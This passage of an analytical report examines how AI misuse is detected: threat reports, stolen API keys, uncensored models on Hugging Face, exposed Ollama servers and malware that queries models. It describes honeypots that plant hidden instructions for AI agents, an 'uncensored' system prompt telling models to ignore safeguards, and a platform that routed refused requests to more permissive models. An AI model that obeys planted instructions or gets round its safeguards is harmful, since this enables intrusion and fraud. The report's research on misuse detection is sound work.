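| The user's own account with the developer | The developer | The user's, if it is genuine |
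| Amazon's Bedrock, in the mode that shares data | Amazon and the developer | Amazon's customer |
| Amazon's Bedrock, in the mode without durable storage | Neither company | Amazon's customer |
| A contract for zero data retention | Nobody, once the model has answered | The customer's |
| An unauthorised reseller | The developer and the reseller | The reseller's, or a false name |
| A stolen key | The developer | The victim's |

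The Bedrock rows follow from Amazon's retention settings. Safeguards can also differ between services. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that Microsoft's Azure applies default content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not. The same request might therefore trigger a warning on one service and pass unnoticed on the other.

#### Zero data retention

Some business customers have contracts under which the provider does not store their requests and answers. They may have good reasons for this, such as medical confidentiality or trade secrets. A classifier can still check a request as it comes in, but an investigator who becomes suspicious a month later cannot go back and read the exchange.

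In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. The request led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform normally sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention. Anthropic seems to have found the platform because this request, and some of the platform developers' own work, had reached it by other routes.

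Anthropic banned the accounts. The operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that retained no data. Anthropic concluded that safe access to such powerful biological tools requires retaining some data and checking who the users are. The company has an interest in keeping more data, but its argument is sound, since it can't investigate a pattern in conversations that no longer exist.

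#### Stolen and resold access

An API key works for anyone who has it. During break-ins at several companies, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole keys belonging to Anthropic's customers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case that Anthropic describes, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month, targeting 42 political organisations, media outlets and related targets and getting into at least 14.

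Anthropic could keep a full record of the attackers' requests, but they would be recorded under the names of innocent customers. The requests were mixed with those customers' normal traffic, so each account's history and payment details would have made the attackers' activity look more trustworthy. The customer may be the first to notice the misuse, for instance from an unexpectedly large bill.

Resellers cause a similar problem. Anthropic found one account that looked like a single customer but served more than a dozen unrelated people, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A company that counts accounts would count these people as one user. It could also count one person as many users, such as a man in Bangladesh who produced fake news through 29 accounts.

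Users may not know which model they are using. According to Anthropic, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Over ten days it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, who Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a particular person. Anthropic therefore had a record of surveillance by someone who thought they were using Kimi. In a separate case, a criminal reseller sold access to "Claude" that actually led to a different model.

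The public evidence for the forwarding is Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic competes with Moonshot. If that account is right, a suspect could subscribe to one model and have text written by another on their computer, so even an investigator with the suspect's receipts could blame the wrong developer.

#### Work split between models

The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a small model from another company to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to edit pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with the other providers. Without that, each might have seen only one apparently harmless part of the business. In 2025, OpenAI similarly found an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use with other companies' models.

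Splitting work this way can also make safeguards look more effective than they are. The biology platform had a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. After a later change, it sent such requests straight to more permissive models, without trying Claude first. In Anthropic's logs this would look like a drop in dangerous requests, when they had only moved to other models. Anthropic knew about the change only because Claude had written much of the platform's code.

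### Can outsiders check the companies' accounts?

Outsiders can sometimes confirm part of a case. In July 2026 Microsoft published an analysis of a technique for infecting hotel guests' devices. Anthropic later attributed the technique to a Russian espionage group that had used Claude. Outsiders can also find victims of scams and posts from influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reproduces posts on X that match text and images from ChatGPT accounts it had banned. Outsiders can verify that such posts existed but must rely on OpenAI to confirm that ChatGPT produced them.

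It is harder to check what the companies leave out. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, about 20 months after it began reporting them. In 2022, when it had far fewer customers, it wrote that it had stopped hundreds of users in under two years. A network can include many users, so the two figures don't conflict, but the comparison illustrates that the number of published cases is a poor measure of the amount of misuse.

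The companies also have interests in what they publish. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI exposed two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. One had criticised the construction of data centres in the United States, and the other had links to accounts spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI has a stake in both subjects because it needs data centres and wants people to trust ChatGPT. It acknowledged that the posts attracted little or no visible engagement and that it could not identify the exact organisation behind the second cluster. These admissions make the report more credible, but they don't explain why OpenAI chose this campaign over others it may have found.

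#### Changes that nobody announces

Outsiders could compare a company's reports over time more easily if they knew when the company had changed its model or safeguards. Abraham and Bucknall studied how well companies disclose such changes. They scored nine developers that offer APIs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on up to 29 questions about their public documents and services. The average score was 44% of the maximum. OpenAI earned the most points and Meta the fewest.

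Eight of the nine companies published some record of changes, but only two marked which changes affected safety. Seven published numerical results from safety tests. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one the company had tested. DeepSeek documented ten releases over 19 months under the same name, "deepseek-chat". Six companies had terms that forbid or might discourage independent testing.

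One person scored the companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study, though a co-author then checked the evidence. The study measured what companies disclose, so a low score doesn't mean that a company monitors its models badly. It did not examine misuse reports, but disclosure also affects how to interpret them. If a company reports fewer scams after six months, the cause could be fewer scammers, a model that refuses more often, or a classifier that misses more scams. Readers can't tell which without knowing whether the model or classifier changed.

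Better disclosure is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each version of a model with a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later check that the version has not changed. Abraham and Bucknall also found that when a developer retires a model, other services may not remove it at the same time. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days later.

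#### When the developer reports nothing

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the period its September report covers. This is better evidence than the report's lack of any mention of GLM-5.3, because Anthropic could search its own records for Fable and Mythos. Anthropic attributes the result partly to strong safeguards, and limited access to Mythos probably also helped. But outsiders cannot repeat the search, and it could have missed an attacker who used a customer's stolen key or whose requests Anthropic had not kept.

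## What public repositories show about modified copies

Even without logs, a developer can see which modified copies of its model people publish. A repository such as Hugging Face shows who uploaded each public model, when they uploaded it, and how often it has been downloaded. Most pages also name a licence and the model it is based on. Anyone can collect this information, so researchers can repeat one another's counts, which they cannot do with the figures in Anthropic's or OpenAI's threat reports. However, the information does not show what people do with the modified models.

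### Three counts of uncensored models

Hugging Face has far too many models for researchers to test each one. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used models' descriptions and related models to infer which ones were uncensored. They searched the site for 15 terms associated with uncensored models and for the names of 41 well-known open-weight models, and added some from a directory and from websites that advertised uncensored chat. They had 17,104 candidates as of July 1, 2025. They then mapped which candidates derived from which earlier models and datasets. A copy of an uncensored model, for example, is probably uncensored too, even if its own page doesn't mention it.

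A classifier that used this map labelled 11,598 of the candidates as uncensored. When the researchers tested it on models whose status they knew, about 99% of those it labelled uncensored were correctly labelled. But these were fairly easy cases, since the uncensored models were openly described as uncensored and the others came from organisations that described their safety training. The classifier may do worse on models with almost empty pages.

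The researchers also tested 84 of the uncensored models and 22 ordinary models with 55 harmful requests. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests without a recognisable refusal, and even the ordinary models answered 23%. An "uncensored" model therefore still refuses some harmful requests, but much less often than an ordinary one.

The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. About three quarters of the 11,598 uncensored models were compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. So much of the growth probably came from people repackaging uncensored models that already existed.

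Hugging Face had more than 700,000 language models by June 2024, and 11,598 is 1.7% of that. This isn't a reliable estimate of the uncensored share, because Lin and colleagues examined only the models their search found, and did so a year later, when the site was larger.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the company 10a Labs, covers models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched in English, Chinese and Japanese, and listed everything 15 prolific uploaders had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the resulting 17,727 candidates in a single pass and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. That left 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges (models made by combining others) and 178 datasets. Nobody checked a sample of these classifications by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

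About 89 originals appeared each month until an easy-to-use tool came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Originals had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each. One uploader's 192 originals had roughly 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged fewer than two. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies.

The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

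| Source | Models | Period | How the source identified them | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | On the site on July 1, 2025 | Search, then a classifier that used declared ancestry | Compressed copies, merges, and some models that never had safeguards |
| 10a Labs | 12,182, without the datasets | Uploaded from January 2024 to early March 2026 | Search, then one pass by GPT-5 | Originals, compressed copies and merges |
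| Stokel-Walker | More than 6,500 | On the site in July 2026 | Tags | Only models with one of three tags |

The first two totals are close partly by coincidence. Lin and colleagues included uploads from 2022 and 2023, which 10a Labs left out, but 10a Labs continued eight months longer. Lin and colleagues also counted any model without proper safeguards as "uncensored", including early models whose developers had never trained them to refuse anything. 10a Labs counted only models whose safeguards someone had intentionally removed, which is closer to the usual meaning.

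The third figure is lower mainly because it depends on tags, which many uploaders presumably don't use. It doesn't show that the number of uncensored models halved between March and July 2026. Removals may explain a little of the difference. One of the three large repackaging accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data.

These methods all miss models whose uploaders used none of the search terms and declared no ancestor. 10a Labs could not identify the original model for about 6% of the repositories it found. Laboratory tests on the weights can sometimes reveal an undeclared ancestor, but nobody has run them on the whole site. The counts also leave out private repositories and files that people share directly. The number of uncensored models in circulation is probably higher than any of the three figures.

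### What 179 million downloads means

According to Lin and colleagues, the 11,598 uncensored models had an average of 15,461 downloads each, which works out to about 179 million downloads in total. That total does not show how many people used the models or how many harmful acts they committed with them.

The ten most downloaded models had about 85 million downloads between them, or 47% of the total. At least seven of the ten are the original developers' versions, not altered copies. Those seven had about 73 million downloads. They are well-known general-purpose models, and most people who downloaded them were probably not looking for an uncensored model. More than nine in ten of the 11,598 models had no more than 10,000 downloads each, well below the average.

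People and programs also download the same model repeatedly. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Hugging Face, studied this in *Economies of Open Intelligence* using the company's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. They still found that old models had implausibly many downloads, because outdated software keeps fetching them. One widely used program, for example, automatically downloads a small model during its own tests, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else.

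To reduce this problem, the researchers often counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. The top ten models on Lin and colleagues' list were all more than a year old by July 2025, so this rule would have excluded their more recent downloads.

Download counts can be a poor measure of misuse. Suppose a company's automatic test fetches a model every day. This adds 365 downloads a year without any misuse, and the limit of one per user per day would not remove any of them. Twenty fraudsters who share one downloaded copy on a memory stick add only one download, but they could use it to produce a million fake bank messages.

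The number of users could also be higher than the total, because a third of the models Lin and colleagues identified had spread to five other platforms, whose downloads are not included. Some uploaders may also inflate their figures. Hugging Face forbids users from manipulating measures such as likes, according to ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, part of a guide to online platforms' rules.

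The 179 million downloads are not directly comparable with the 2.2 billion in Longpre and colleagues' data, because the larger figure follows stricter counting rules and includes image and speech models as well as text models. The ratio between them, about 8%, is therefore not the share of downloads that go to uncensored models. Download counts are more useful for comparing similar models or following one kind of model over time, as long as the counting method stays the same.

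### Downloads and licences of copies

A developer that checks only the download count on its own page may miss much of its model's spread. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models received more than 22% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. A single compressed copy of one of Meta's smallest Llama models accounted for 1.0% of these downloads, while Meta itself was not among the ten most downloaded developers. Longpre and colleagues can credit such a download to either the copy's maker or the original developer. Both choices are reasonable, but they can give very different impressions of how widely people use a company's models.

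Most modified copies are harmless and make models cheaper to run. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news report published the day after the model was released, put the smallest version at 217 gigabytes and the full version at about 753.

Uncensored models spread through the same kind of repackaging. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that published original uncensored models and at least 1,011 that repackaged them. Only 24% of the first group also repackaged models, and 10a Labs found no sign that the two groups coordinated. Someone who removes a model's refusals can therefore reach many users without further work, because strangers will repackage the model for different computers.

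Licences give a developer little control over these copies. Longpre and colleagues examined the licences of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Models with no documented licence accounted for 17% of downloads up to 2022 and 31% in 2025. The share for models with an acceptable-use policy, which can forbid uses such as fraud or hacking, fell from 14.5% in 2023 to 9.7% in 2025. Longpre and colleagues describe a steep decline in licences that allow open use, but their figures show a mild one, and these licences still covered 55% of downloads in 2025. Models that asked people to accept conditions or share information before downloading made up 3.6%.

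There is also some evidence that some businesses ignore the licences. Lin and colleagues identified 98 uncensored models behind 52 websites that offered services such as adult role-play or help with hacking. The licences of 25 of these models restricted commercial use, but 25 of the websites used them commercially anyway. These businesses operated openly, some with paying subscribers, which made them much easier to sue than a fraudster working at home.

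### Applications built on uncensored models

To find software that uses uncensored models, Lin and colleagues searched GitHub for the names of the models they had identified and found 229 applications. Two security professionals reviewed the applications by hand and judged 14, or 6%, to be malicious. All 14 were for sexual or other adult role-play and storytelling. Most of the rest let people run a model on their own computer for harmless purposes.

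10a Labs narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. At the earlier study's rate of 6%, there would have been about 100. The rest of the difference could reflect a real change, since GitHub users created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 or more by late 2025. But 10a Labs also searched more broadly and counted projects that merely recommended an uncensored model. Its definition of malicious covered hacking, fraud, malware and any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards.

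The 411 are therefore a mixed group. Only nine of the 1,643 applications were dedicated malware generators. Another 257 were cybersecurity tools, which both attackers and defenders might use. GitHub deliberately allows such tools and assumes that people publish them with good intentions, though in rare cases it may restrict one to disrupt an ongoing attack. To decide whether someone has built an AI tool for a prohibited purpose, such as making sexual images of people without their consent, GitHub considers how the project is set up, documented and marketed. A classifier based on project descriptions uses much the same evidence, which doesn't show whether anyone has used the software to cause harm.

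Developers began creating applications at a faster rate in mid-2025, several months before the surge in new uncensored models. 10a Labs attributes the faster rate to a service that made the models much easier to install. If that is right, further uploads may matter less than how easy the existing models are to use.

### Is an uncensored model misuse?

Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean designing it for those purposes. A moderator has to judge the purpose largely from the model's name and description, so a change of name might determine whether the same weights break the rule. Lin and colleagues treat uploading an uncensored model as a violation in itself, which seems to go further than the policy.

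Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, and uploaders must take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that others will use their content to generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* adds that the company can act against new kinds of risk that the policy doesn't list. In practice, the company relies heavily on users. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) describes encouraging uploaders and users to resolve conflicts between themselves, with the company "intervening only when necessary".

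Users can report a repository, and Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that each report opens a public discussion. This makes the process more transparent but may discourage people who don't want to accuse an uploader publicly. People who want an uncensored model have no reason to report it, and those later harmed by its use will probably never see its page.

Lin and colleagues found that 1,916 of their uncensored models, or 16.5%, carried a "Not-For-All-Audience" label. They interpret this as the share that Hugging Face had identified as breaking its policy, but it is better understood as the share of uncensored models still on the site that carried a warning. Models that the company had already removed could not appear in the data.

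Some people who remove refusals from models argue that doing so isn't misuse. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine". Refusals sometimes obstruct legitimate work, as they did when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in.

The stated purposes of the models partly support this argument. Lin and colleagues used descriptions and tags to identify 3,446 models intended for adult role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity, with some models in several categories. Adults who write erotic fiction with a model are not committing fraud or breaking into computers. But the researchers also describe a role-play service that hosted prompts involving the sexual abuse of children, and a stated purpose doesn't limit what a model can do, so someone could download a role-play model and have it write fake bank messages.

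Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distributing ready-made models to everyone is a different matter. His argument is about marginal risk. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain why models refuse requests, said he felt "a bit torn". Uploading an uncensored model doesn't harm anyone by itself, but it can make misuse easier for people who would otherwise have given up. The public counts don't measure how many such people there are.

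### What a takedown achieves

In early October 2026, about five weeks after Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, Hugging Face removed a modified version. Its name advertised it as a model for offensive cyber operations that would not refuse requests.

In November the same uploader still offered another uncensored version of GLM-5.3, though people had to accept conditions to download it. It refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Stokel-Walker also found a version from someone else, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its creators claimed to have tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when he asked why it had removed one such model and not others.

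Hugging Face may have deleted this version because of its name, which stated a purpose that the policy forbids. If so, Hugging Face enforced a rule about what uploaders may advertise but did little to limit what attackers could obtain. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after they removed its safety restrictions. A version with a more discreet name would probably have been about as useful to an attacker as the deleted one.

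Still, the takedown may have deterred casual users, and it may have worked better than taking down a small model would. A modified GLM-5.3 takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so few people will keep a spare copy or pay to host one. Smaller models are easy to store and share. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of uncensored models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, about a hundredth of GLM-5.3's size or less.

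The effect of a takedown also depends on how many other copies exist. If Hugging Face removes an original, the model may disappear from public view if nobody has repackaged it, but if other accounts host nine compressed copies, people can use one of those. When the account with 936 compressed copies disappeared, the site lost about 11% of all the copies 10a Labs had counted. 10a Labs reports that the models persist as copies elsewhere but doesn't say how many of the 936 are still available, so it is hard to judge how much the removal achieved.

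Image models show more clearly how files move from one site to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users uploaded more than 5,000 models that recreate real people's likenesses to Hugging Face after the model-sharing site Civitai banned them under pressure from payment processors. Hugging Face later removed some models of this kind, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found in June 2026 that many others remained. Most of the uploaders Transformer had previously identified still appeared to have accounts, though some or all of their content was gone.

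10a Labs suggests that acting against a few large repackagers would affect availability more than acting against the many people who make originals. Closing the three largest accounts would have removed just over half of the compressed copies in its data. But others could repackage the same originals, since much of the work is automatic. Uncensored models were also only a small part of one of the three accounts' output, so closing that account would mostly have removed ordinary models.

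Takedowns also make later counts harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues could include only models that were still public when they collected their data, and Hugging Face shows outsiders a model's downloads for only the past 30 days. 10a Labs could describe the vanished account only because it had already collected the data. A researcher who counted uncensored models after a wave of removals would find fewer, even if thousands of people had kept the files. Hugging Face may have internal download records for the version of GLM-5.3 that disappeared in October, but outsiders can no longer look up its download count.

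## What outside investigators find: network scans, decoys and case reports

Outsiders have three main ways to find out how people use downloaded models. They can scan the internet for computers that run these models and accept requests from anyone. They can set up decoy machines that look vulnerable and record attacks. Or they can start from a harm, such as a piece of malware or a propaganda website, and try to work out which model contributed to it.

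### Scans of exposed servers

Ollama is a free program for running downloaded models on one's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from that computer, but the owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. Ollama's interface doesn't ask for a login, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*. Anyone who finds an open server can therefore list, use or copy its models, or add new ones.

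The largest study of such servers is SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, which scans the public internet. Over 293 days in 2025, the two security companies made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries. They recorded which models each server offered, what the models could do and, where visible, the system prompt, which is a standing instruction that a model receives before each conversation.

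Probably far fewer than 175,108 servers were open at any one time. The observations averaged about 24,700 a day, and 36% of the servers appeared only once. About 23,000 servers that stayed open for long periods accounted for most of the observations. The total may also count some machines more than once, because the network addresses of home internet connections can change.

Meta's Llama was the most common model family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. Most models were small or medium-sized, and 72% of the compressed formats the companies saw stored each weight in only four bits. Models like these can write fake bank messages, but they are much weaker than GLM-5.3 at breaking into computers. The study is therefore more informative about the equipment available for spam and fraud than about advanced hacking.

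At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, used a standard "uncensored" system prompt that told the model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelOne calls this count a lower bound because the scan could read only some of the prompts. The method could also miss servers running uncensored models, which don't need such a prompt. But some owners of the 201 servers may have only wanted adult role-play.

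SentinelOne also says criminals could use other people's servers while the owners paid for the electricity. If a server was in a home, its traffic would seem to come from an ordinary household. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Carrier Management (2026) that people were using this capacity for many purposes, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal", and compared it to an iceberg. But a list of installed models doesn't show how much of the use was criminal.

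#### Traces left by strangers

On November 10, 2026, the security company Rapid7 scanned 7,675 open Ollama servers and found evidence of outside access on 4,209 of them, or 54.8%. When a stranger adds a model, the model's name appears in the server's list. According to Cornelißen, 3,091 servers had labels such as "zzvitals-beacon", some of which included the server's own network address. On 1,817 servers, someone had loaded a model from a bare network address instead of a named site.

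A label containing the server's address suggests that someone was cataloguing open servers, perhaps to use them later or to sell access, though a researcher running a test could also have added it. The method misses strangers who used a model already on the server, because this adds nothing to the list. The figure of more than half is therefore probably an underestimate of outside access, but it is not an estimate of how many servers criminals have used.

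#### Why the counts differ

| Scan | Date | Open Ollama servers | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | September 2025 | 1,139 | One query on the search engine Shodan |
| SentinelOne and Censys | 293 days in 2025 | 175,108 | Every server seen at least once |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | More than 25,000 | The same Shodan query as Cisco Talos |
| Rapid7 | November 10, 2026 | 7,675 | Servers found open in a scan on one day |

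The two Shodan counts come from insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*. The count of open servers rose 22-fold in seven months, but Shodan also got better at recognising Ollama during that time, which the writer thinks explains some of the increase but not all of it. Rapid7's lower figure doesn't mean that most owners closed their servers between April and November, because the two scans used different methods.

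The number of servers a scan finds also depends on which ports it checks. A server receives different kinds of traffic on numbered ports, and Ollama has a usual one. Censys' *Ollama Drama* describes an earlier count of 10,600 servers, more than a quarter of which did not use that port, so a scan that checked only the usual port would have missed them.

Counts of exposed AI software in general are even weaker evidence of misuse of open-weight models. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63% more than in October 2025. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports the same increase. But about 43% of the servers found in July ran n8n, a program that connects AI models to services like Slack and Google Drive. Censys also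 notes that exposure doesn't prove anyone has broken into a server.

The security organisation Shadowserver looked for AI hacking tools, which are closer to misuse, and found about 4,200 exposed copies worldwide (Abdullahi, 2026, *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances*). Security testers also use such tools, so an investigator would still need to know whose systems each copy was attacking to identify misuse.

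These scans can find only servers that someone has left reachable. They miss any server behind a password, as well as the laptop of a fraudster who keeps Ollama's default setting. Nobody knows how many private servers exist for each exposed one, so we can't estimate a total from the counts.

Even after a server is found, there may be little anyone can do about it. SentinelOne could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. A cloud company can switch off a customer's machine, but a security company has no authority over a computer in somebody's home.

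### Decoys

Security researchers have long used decoys, called honeypots, to study attackers. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, adapted them to look for AI agents that break into computers without a person directing each step. Their organisation, Palisade Research, set up fake servers at ten network addresses in several countries. It gave some of them names like those of government defence sites and got them listed on search engines popular with hackers.

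The fake servers' text, such as the welcome message, contained hidden instructions for language models. One instruction was to enter a particular harmless command before continuing. An ordinary attack program could not interpret this, but an agent might follow it. A curious person might too, so the researchers also measured how quickly each visitor responded. In their own tests, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically responded within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read the message and type a reply.

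In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight suspected AI agents. Reworr and Volkov describe two of the eight. One answered in 1.7 seconds. They thought the other, which often took more than ten seconds, was probably a person.

By December 2025, the public dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 attempts. Fourteen had passed the hidden-instruction test, and three of those had also passed the timing test.

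#### How many were false alarms?

Palisade has not measured a false-alarm rate, which would be hard to do because attackers don't confirm whether they used an agent. If all 11 slow responses came from people, 79% of the suspected agents were false alarms. The rate would be lower if some of the 11 came from agents, which is possible because a model that reasons for a while before it acts would fail the timing test.

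The three fast responses are better evidence, but they aren't conclusive. Most ordinary attack programs also respond in under 1.7 seconds, so speed only rules out people. The evidence for an AI agent is then how the visitor responded to the hidden instructions. With so many attempts, even a test that wrongly flagged one in a million would produce about 17 false alarms, more than the 14 visitors Palisade suspected. The actual rate of false alarms may be far lower, since it is hard to see how a simple password-guessing program would answer a question by accident.

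The 14 attempts may also have come from fewer than 14 attackers, since the dashboard lists only seven network addresses for them. Three of these addresses produced ten of the attempts, and none of the ten passed the timing test.

AI agents may carry out more than one attack in several million. Simple programs inflate the total by trying the same server again and again, while an agent might need only one attempt. The busiest address on the dashboard made 156,368 attempts by itself. The hidden instructions also don't work on every agent, and one that ignores them looks like any other program.

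Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that they could not see attacks on better-protected targets, or attackers who use AI as a tool but make the decisions themselves. For example, someone who has a model write a phishing email never needs to connect to a decoy. The dashboard's figures also end in 2025, before the release of models like Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, so they are weak evidence about how common AI attackers were in late 2026.

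A decoy also usually can't identify the model behind an attack. The researchers tried to get suspected agents to reveal their system prompts, which might have contained clues, but the fast visitor did not reveal its own. Even if all three fast visitors were AI agents, we don't know whether they used open-weight models.

#### Decoys that imitate model servers

Other researchers have set up decoys that look like AI servers. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) describes how decoys run by the company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Analysts thought the attackers were mainly looking for weaknesses to use later. These sessions are evidence that people want to get access to other people's AI servers, but the attackers may not have used AI themselves.

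OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy of this kind, a fake model server that someone had found and included among "free" models offered to others. In August 2026, a real programming agent connected to it and sent its session history, the names of its working folders and a list of its tools. The agent's owner may well have been an ordinary programmer who wanted to save money. Still, the episode shows that people do pass on access to servers they don't own, and that whoever runs such a server can see much of what its users are doing.

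### Working back from malware

Investigators who start from a harm need a clue that connects it to a particular model. Malware that contacts a model while it runs is unusually helpful, because it has to contain the model's address and its prompts, and may also contain an API key. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a search through a year of files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking, which found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Many of these files were presumably harmless, so the researchers also checked the prompts for signs of malicious intent.

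Searching for keys works best for models accessed through a company's service. Someone who runs Ollama on their own server doesn't need a key, though investigators might still identify the malware by its prompts.

#### LAMEHUG

On July 10, 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned that government bodies were receiving emails sent in the name of a ministry official. The attachment contained a program that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), the program collected information about the victim's computer, copied documents and sent them to the attackers. It got the commands for these tasks by sending written descriptions of them through Hugging Face's API to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

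CERT-UA identified the model from the program itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, names the same model, so there is little doubt about which one the program queried. CERT-UA had only moderate confidence that the attackers were APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services. Google attributed the malware to APT28 without that qualification and said it was the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation.

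Every request had to go through Hugging Face's service, so Hugging Face could have logged it. Google thinks the attackers probably used stolen access tokens, in which case the account names would have pointed to innocent customers. But the requests came from infected computers, whose network addresses might have helped investigators find other victims. Hugging Face could also revoke the tokens. Alibaba, which had published the weights, could neither see the requests nor revoke the tokens.

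Google's response to another piece of malware shows how much easier this is for a developer that runs its own model. PROMPTFLUX, which was still experimental, prompted Google's closed model Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google disabled the accounts and other resources involved, and improved its classifiers and Gemini. Billy Leonard of Google told Axios, in *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), that the company could add safeguards to Gemini, but that hackers might be able to turn down the safeguards of models they download.

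LAMEHUG's designers could have avoided leaving these traces. The descriptions they sent to Qwen were fixed, so they could have generated the commands once on a private computer and put them in the malware. CERT-UA would then have found an ordinary program for stealing documents, with no sign of a language model. Attackers probably get most of their help from models in this way, before an attack begins, since a model can write code, emails or plans long in advance.

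#### Criminal chatbots

Some criminals sell other criminals access to chatbots. Cato Networks (2025) investigated one such service, Nytheon AI, by examining its code and network traffic and searching for information online. It found that the operators ran several open-weight models with Ollama. One of them, based on Meta's Llama 3.2, had "Uncensored" in its name on Hugging Face.

The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* describes two similar tools, one using Grok through the API of its developer, xAI, and the other using the open-weight model Mixtral. A researcher told the outlet that xAI could in theory recognise the first tool's system prompt and revoke its API keys, though the sellers might keep coming back. But the sellers could run Mixtral on their own machines, where its developer could not stop them.

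The seller of a criminal chatbot hosts the model for its customers, so its servers may hold their requests and payment records, which the police could seize. Criminals who buy access to an open-weight model this way may therefore leave more evidence than those who download the same model and run it at home.

### CopyCop and private Llama models

CopyCop, a Russian propaganda network, set up at least 300 fake news sites in the first part of 2025, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). The security company thinks John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow, very likely runs the network with support from Russian military intelligence. It also found evidence that CopyCop generates articles with uncensored versions of Llama on its own servers instead of relying on Western AI services.

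The evidence came from several places:

- In February 2025, an article on one of the sites included a message in which the model gave its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, as January 2023.
- At a public event in Moscow, Dougan complained that Western models were biased and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama.
- In an interview with French television, the camera showed a script on his screen that used Ollama.
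- A server with ties to Dougan displayed a login page for Open WebUI, a program that people often use to talk to models on their own machines.
- The Washington Post and the US Treasury had reported that Russian military intelligence paid for his AI servers.

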